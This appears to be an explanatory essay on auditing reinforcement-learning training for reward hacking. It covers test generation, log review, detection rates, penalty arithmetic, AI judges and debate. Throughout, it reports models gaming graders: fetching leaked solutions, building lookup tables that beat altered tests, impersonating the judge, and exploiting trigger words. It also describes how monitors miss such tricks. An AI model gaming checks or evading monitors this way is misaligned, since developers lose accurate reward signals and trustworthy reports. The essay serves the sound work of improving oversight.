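A stronger model may write exploits that the same auditor no longer recognises. As the detection rate falls, the penalty needed to make exploits unprofitable rises, so a penalty that works today can become too small. Whether audits keep up depends on what auditors do, how often they err and whether they improve as fast as the models they check.

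### What a careful audit involves

For coding tasks, an audit usually starts with more thorough tests. *TestJack* uses an AI agent to check each passing attempt. The agent builds three copies of the software project: one with the model's changes, one with a reference solution and one with no changes. It breaks the task description into requirements and looks for those that the original tests don't check. For each fault it suspects, it writes a new test, which counts only if the reference solution passes it and the model's version fails. A second agent then discards any test that checks for something the task description doesn't require. Anyone can rerun the remaining tests to check the audit's findings.

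Tests reveal little about how a model reached its answer, and some exploits produce a correct answer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi's account of training two large models, describes a model that had to fix a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool. The model installed a newer release that already contained the fix and read its source code. No test of the finished fix would expose this, but the log of the model's commands does. Xiaomi's auditing agent therefore reads the complete logs of four attempts at the same task, along with the tests and the reference solution. It writes down what a correct solution requires, judges each attempt and compares its judgement with the reward the attempt earned.

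An auditor can also replay an episode. The Accio Team's *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) describes sealed records of the exact text the model saw and wrote, and of its changes to files and services. The team fixes the grading rules before the model starts and hides them from it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) replayed the three best-scoring sessions in each of their training environments. They rebuilt the finished program from the record of the model's edits and checked what it really did.

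Human experts are the slowest auditors. According to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks in 404 engineer-hours, about 50 minutes for each task they changed. Xiaomi's models produced about 25,000 episodes in every training step. If a human audit of an episode took 50 minutes, auditing every episode in a step would take about 21,000 hours, and auditing one in a thousand would take about 21 hours.

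For some work, such as a forecast or a trading strategy, the best audit is to wait and see what happens. The result is hard to dispute, but it may arrive after the training run has ended.

### Audits in large training runs

Xiaomi combined several of these methods. Before training, it removed leaked solutions from its environments and used a "hack agent" to search for remaining ways to cheat. It fixed the problems and repeated the search until the agent found none. During training, an AI grader compared attempts at the same coding task. When it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked or external answer, the system set its reward to zero. The logged share of confirmed exploits stayed below 2% throughout training for both models. For the larger model, which has about a trillion parameters, grading took 12.7% of the compute used for reinforcement learning.

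Apart from a set of tasks with high pass rates, the grader examined every group of coding attempts that included both passes and failures, and a caught exploit scored no worse than an honest failure. This setup therefore differs from the scheme of rare audits and heavy penalties.

Zarov and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments, where teams of AI agents worked toward a shared reward. Every one to three days, they ran an audit round covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. Automated checks looked for:

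- events that should be impossible, such as a session with two final results;
- sessions lost to crashes;
- suspicious commands, such as reading the grader's files;
- large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score, and the sessions with the highest scores.

The researchers confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it. The check for identical scores works because a model that gives the same answer to everything always gets the same score. One task asked for a WebAssembly interpreter. Printing "error" for every program scored 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

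Zarov and colleagues responded mostly by repairing environments, making 305 fixes during the run. When they closed one route to an exploit, the model often found another. After they removed later versions of the code from the history of one set of tasks, the model downloaded the solution from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the rest. Zarov and colleagues concluded that the model being trained was their most thorough auditor, since many kinds of fault first came to light in its behaviour rather than in human reviews of the environments' code.

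A logged exploit rate counts only the exploits the audit can recognise. If the auditor recognises 80% of exploits, a logged rate of 2% means about 2.5% of episodes are exploits. If it recognises only 20%, the true share is 10%. A kind of exploit the auditor never recognises won't appear in the log, however common it becomes. Xiaomi's rule for setting rewards to zero concerned leaked and external answers, so it wouldn't cover a faulty program that passes because the tests are weak.

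A search that finds nothing has the same limit. Zarov and colleagues also trained on an openly available set of MiMo coding tasks, and found that the finished solution was still on the main branch of the code's history in 519 of 2,698 tasks. These tasks may differ from those in Xiaomi's own run, so this doesn't show that Xiaomi's 2% was wrong, but it does show that different people using different methods can find exploits in tasks that their publisher considered ready for use.

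### How often audits are wrong

Audits can accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones, and more thorough tests can make wrongful rejections more common. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used two families of AI models to audit SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks taken from real projects. When a model flagged a test as possibly rejecting correct solutions, it had to write a correct solution and show that it failed the test. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% had at least one test that rejected a correct solution. In one case, the test called a private function that the task description didn't mention.

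These faulty tests were most common on the tasks that looked hardest. In a sample of tasks for training a nine-billion-parameter model, 74% of those the model never solved had a test that rejected correct solutions, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. On such tasks, the grader may fail honest work, which leaves exploiting it as the only way to pass. An audit of passes alone will miss this, so a developer needs to audit some failures too. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the original ones.

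Tests also accept wrong programs. Zhang and colleagues' auditors judged 26.1% of passing solutions to the audited tasks wrong and couldn't settle the status of another 37.3%. Two of the researchers independently checked 15 of the solutions judged wrong, and one agreed on 10 while the other agreed on 12. The sample is small and people also miss faults, but a penalty based on the auditors' verdicts would probably have hit some honest work. In *TestJack*, the careful procedure found that 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts by leading models violated a requirement of their task.

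How easily a test suite can be exploited also depends on who attacks it. *Auditing Reward Hackability* asked AI models to write incorrect solutions that would pass the tests of 49 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8% over three runs against the same tests. An estimate of a grader's weakness therefore goes out of date when a stronger model appears, so developers should repeat it with the strongest attacker available.

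The same work shows why auditors should run code instead of only reading it. A language model judged whether new tests blocked particular exploits. Running the tests could check 61 of its "yes" answers, and 30 of those were wrong.

### When detection falls

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors by automatic graders. They report that the share of wrong answers one AI checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. Suppose this checker audited 5% of passes, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. On a task the model can't solve honestly, the gap between the rewards for a pass and a caught exploit would have to rise from 29 to 118 for exploiting to earn no more than failing. If the developer left the gap at 29, each exploit would earn 0.75 on average.

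Raising the penalty would also punish honest work on hard problems more heavily, because this checker rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% for the easiest quarter. An honest pass on a hard problem would earn about 0.28 on average at a gap of 29, but about −1.9 at a gap of 118, far less than a failure would earn.

No audit rate or penalty helps if the audit has a complete blind spot. Zarov and colleagues found one in an environment where agents had to write a C compiler. The environment tested the compilers on altered inputs to catch programs that had memorised the expected outputs, but the alterations only renamed variables and changed spacing. One agent built a lookup table that ignored names and spacing. It gave the right output for all 518 altered inputs and scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289. Deeper alterations, such as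 rewriting constants, made the table fail 98.6% of the time.

Whether a model finds a blind spot depends on the kind of error that causes it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) introduced errors into an otherwise perfect grader and used it to train small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Random errors were unrelated to the content of the answer, whereas systematic errors depended on a feature the model could learn to produce or avoid. The table shows the typical outcomes, with accuracy figures from Gupta and Joshi's summary.

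| Error built into the grader | Effect on the model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | Rose to 85.6% |
| Rejects or accepts some answers at random | Rose more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Stalled at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalled at 64.3% |
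| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Fell to 0.6% |

Both keywords guaranteed a reward, but only "python" made the model lose its ability to calculate. The model could begin with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic, but to use "python" it wrote code and made up the output. The damage increased with how often the trigger appeared before training and how much extra reward it brought. A trigger that worked only half the time brought too little extra reward for the model to adopt it.

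A rare miss that the model can easily repeat may do more harm than frequent random ones, so an auditor's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it protects training. Egashira and colleagues saw training collapse even when the grader accepted very few wrong answers at the start, so testing the auditor before training wouldn't have revealed the danger. Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with real AI judges. In one study, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

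### Why audits might keep up

Auditing fewer episodes leaves more computing power for each audit. In the training of the larger MiMo model, grading used about 29% as much computing power as producing the answers. If Xiaomi had used the same amount to audit a random 1% of episodes, each audit could have used about 29 times as much computing power as producing the answer did.

Auditing less often raises the break-even gap unless the detection rate rises in proportion. Suppose a quick audit catches 80% of crude exploits and 2% of subtle ones, while a thorough audit catches all the crude ones and 60% of the subtle ones. Switching from quick audits of 5% of episodes to thorough audits of 1% raises the break-even gap from 25 to 100 for crude exploits, but lowers it from 1,000 to 167 for subtle ones. A developer would therefore do better to combine frequent quick audits with a few thorough ones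 than to use only one kind.

Checking a solution is often easier than producing one. Writing a compiler may take weeks, but a single program that it compiles wrongly proves it faulty. *Auditing Reward Hackability* compared 873 training solutions with reference solutions by running both on probing inputs, which cost about five cents per solution in AI model calls. This advantage shrinks when there is no reference solution. It also shrinks when the auditor must judge a final answer reached through flawed reasoning, because the answer may still be right and the auditor has to solve the problem to find out.

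A third reason for optimism is that a stronger model can help its own auditor. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems using RLAIF (reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the rewards). The judge was a smaller, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

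With the judge alone, the model learned to persuade the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. Less than a third of the way through training, the rate of this trick had reached about 90%. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued against each solution and earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The judge's verdicts then stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with the judge alone, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers against known solutions.

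The gain in peak accuracy is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining. That matters more, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training. But the method needed careful adjustment. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques that swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. Their judge also read every answer, so the experiment doesn't show what debate would add to rare audits.

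An auditor can also train against an opponent. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to find exploits in a reward model, a grader that predicts human preferences, and a small classifier to recognise those exploits from the reward model's internal activity. They updated the classifier when the attacker was getting past it, and kept training it on earlier exploits that had fooled it. They then used the finished classifier to reduce suspicious rewards while training a new model.

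In Beigi and colleagues' coding experiments on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, 3.8% of answers gamed the tests before reinforcement learning. That rose to 56.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning but only 18.4% with the classifier, which prevented most of the increase. A classifier trained on one type of exploit also helped against others. They did not update the classifier during the final training because they expected it to withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training after its contest with the attacker. That may not hold for a longer run or a much stronger model.

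Some audit failures may also be simple to fix. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors on a problem that a 20-line program can solve optimally. The models did little better than guessing, and their shortfall had no clear relation to their general ability, although nine models are too few to reveal anything but a large effect. Giving seven of the models the procedure to follow raised their average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. Better instructions may therefore improve an audit immediately, and a developer can't rely on a more capable auditor to notice something that nobody has told it to look for.

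### Evidence on a widening gap

Few experiments directly measure what happens as models become more capable than their overseers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a game between players of unequal ability, rated on the Elo scale used in chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. With trusted models supervising a model 400 points stronger, which can then help supervise the next, the estimated success rate of oversight was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about backdoors hidden in code and 9.4% in war games. All four rates were lower when the supervised system was stronger still.

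If audits covered 5% of episodes and had these detection rates, the break-even gap would be about 39 for debate and 213 for war games. Both gaps are feasible if false alarms are rare, so even weak oversight might deter exploits whose detection is a matter of chance. But a model in training can learn which moves succeed against a fixed auditor, and the detection rate for those moves would be much lower than the game's average.

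Researchers disagree about whether exploitation speeds up because the judge is weak or because the model is far ahead of it. A fixed auditor could remain useful for many generations of models if only its own ability matters, but it would become less reliable with each generation if the gap between judge and model matters. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fifty words. Exploitation sped up, which fits both explanations. Adding a round of debate, in which the solver answered the critic, brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique.

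*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) includes a test of a judge with 39% as many parameters as the model it graded. The test showed no sign that the size gap itself mattered. But the two were close in ability, with the judge solving 58.5% of the problems and the model it graded solving 61%. The judge also came from a different model family. The test therefore leaves open whether audits stay accurate when the auditor is much less capable than the model it audits.

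*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that rule-based graders reject more correct answers as models improve, and that models exploit AI judges during training. An audit that combines both kinds of grader may therefore raise more false alarms and miss more exploits.

### Why audits might fall behind

Expert judgement limits many audits. When no expert can follow a proof or a design, a human auditor can judge only whether it looks right, and training would reward work for looking right. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone must still judge whether the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that reported 4,833 faults, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

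Kenton and colleagues found a further obstacle when they trained a critic with access to the right answers. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones accurately, but made slow progress at convincing the judge of the truth. So a strong model may detect a wrong answer and be rewarded for saying so, yet fail to convince the auditor. When the judge was weak, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solver, and the judge often accepted them.

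Auditors may also share the model's errors, or each other's. Shared errors make adding more auditors a less effective way to cover one auditor's blind spots. According to Gupta and Joshi, a panel of nine leading AI judges carried only about as much information as two independent ones. If each judge misses 20% of exploits, two independent judges would both miss 4% of them, while nine would all miss about one in two million. An auditor probably shares more of the model's errors when both come from the same developer and learned from similar data, because an argument that convinces the model may convince the auditor too.

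Real outcomes avoid this problem but come too late to train on. If a forecast proves dishonest after a year, a penalty can't change a model that finished training months earlier. Developers can use past events instead, but the model may remember what happened. In a cricket-betting environment, Zarov and colleagues found that the model won 61.8% of its bets, while the market's odds implied it would win 57.5%. This is consistent with the model knowing the results from its training data. Slow outcomes are more useful for checking the auditors, since they show which past verdicts were right.

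The auditor also has less to learn from than the model does. Each episode gives the model new information about what earns reward, but the auditor needs correct labels, which must come from people in doubtful cases. An archive of known exploits can partly offset this, because the model then has to find an exploit that no earlier version has tried.

Auditors need checking too, and so does whoever checks them. Zarov and colleagues faced this problem with agents that had full control of the computers they worked on. The agents could replace almost any program there, including the ones that checked for tampering and any program added to verify those checks. The researchers therefore made the checks rely on systems outside the agents' reach. Audits that depend on judgement have no such outside system, so the final verdict rests with a person or model whose mistakes nobody else will catch.

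### Signs that an audit is falling behind

Developers can estimate the detection rate by planting known exploits in the audit queue. If the auditor catches 40 of 50, its detection rate for such exploits is probably between 67% and 89%. A sample of 50 can reveal a collapse in the detection rate but not a slow decline. To notice a fall from 80% to 70%, a developer would need several hundred planted exploits of each kind.

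The source of the planted exploits matters as much as their number. If they come from an old model, the measured detection rate may stay at 80% while the model in training uses tricks that the old one could not have devised. Plants should therefore come from the strongest attacker available, including the model itself when prompted to find exploits, and from recent discoveries in real episodes. Simple plants are also useful. Zarov and colleagues recommend checking that programs which always pass, always fail or return nothing score close to zero. The Accio Team similarly runs deliberately invalid solutions to check that they receive lower grades.

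A blind re-audit can find exploits that nobody planted. A second auditor examines the same episodes without seeing the first auditor's verdicts, and the overlap between their findings indicates how much both have missed. In *Auditing Reward Hackability*, one AI reviewer judged 60 of 169 suspicious solutions wrong. A different model, reviewing blind, agreed on 56 and judged 32 others wrong. If the second reviewer's verdicts were correct, the first had caught 56 of 88 wrong solutions, or 64%.

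If the two had also made their mistakes independently, the total number of wrong solutions would be about 60 × 88 / 56, or 94, only two more than they found between them. But reviewers that tend to miss the same errors agree too often, which makes this estimate too low. Some of the extra 32 may also be false alarms, since a third reviewer sided with the first about as often as with the second. Both problems are further reasons to use a different method for some re-audits.

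Auditors should also re-examine episodes that the audit cleared. Zhang and colleagues re-checked a random sample of 79 tasks that their audit had approved and found errors in two. That suggests an error rate of about 2.5% among approved tasks, though a sample of this size can't rule out a rate as high as 9%. Repeating the check every few weeks would show how the error rate changes over time.

Two further measurements take little extra work. The developer can mix in tasks with known answers and track how often the auditor's verdicts are correct, as Kenton and colleagues did with their maths problems. If the model's reward rises while the auditor's accuracy falls, the model is learning to exploit the auditor. A drop in the length or depth of the auditor's reports can also be a warning sign. When Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000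 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Developers can also save a random sample of episodes from each stage of training and audit them again when a better auditor becomes available. If the new auditor finds the same small number of missed exploits at every stage, the old one kept up with the model. If the number rises in later stages while the old auditor's detection rate for planted exploits stays constant, the old auditor still recognised familiar exploits but missed new ones the model had learned.
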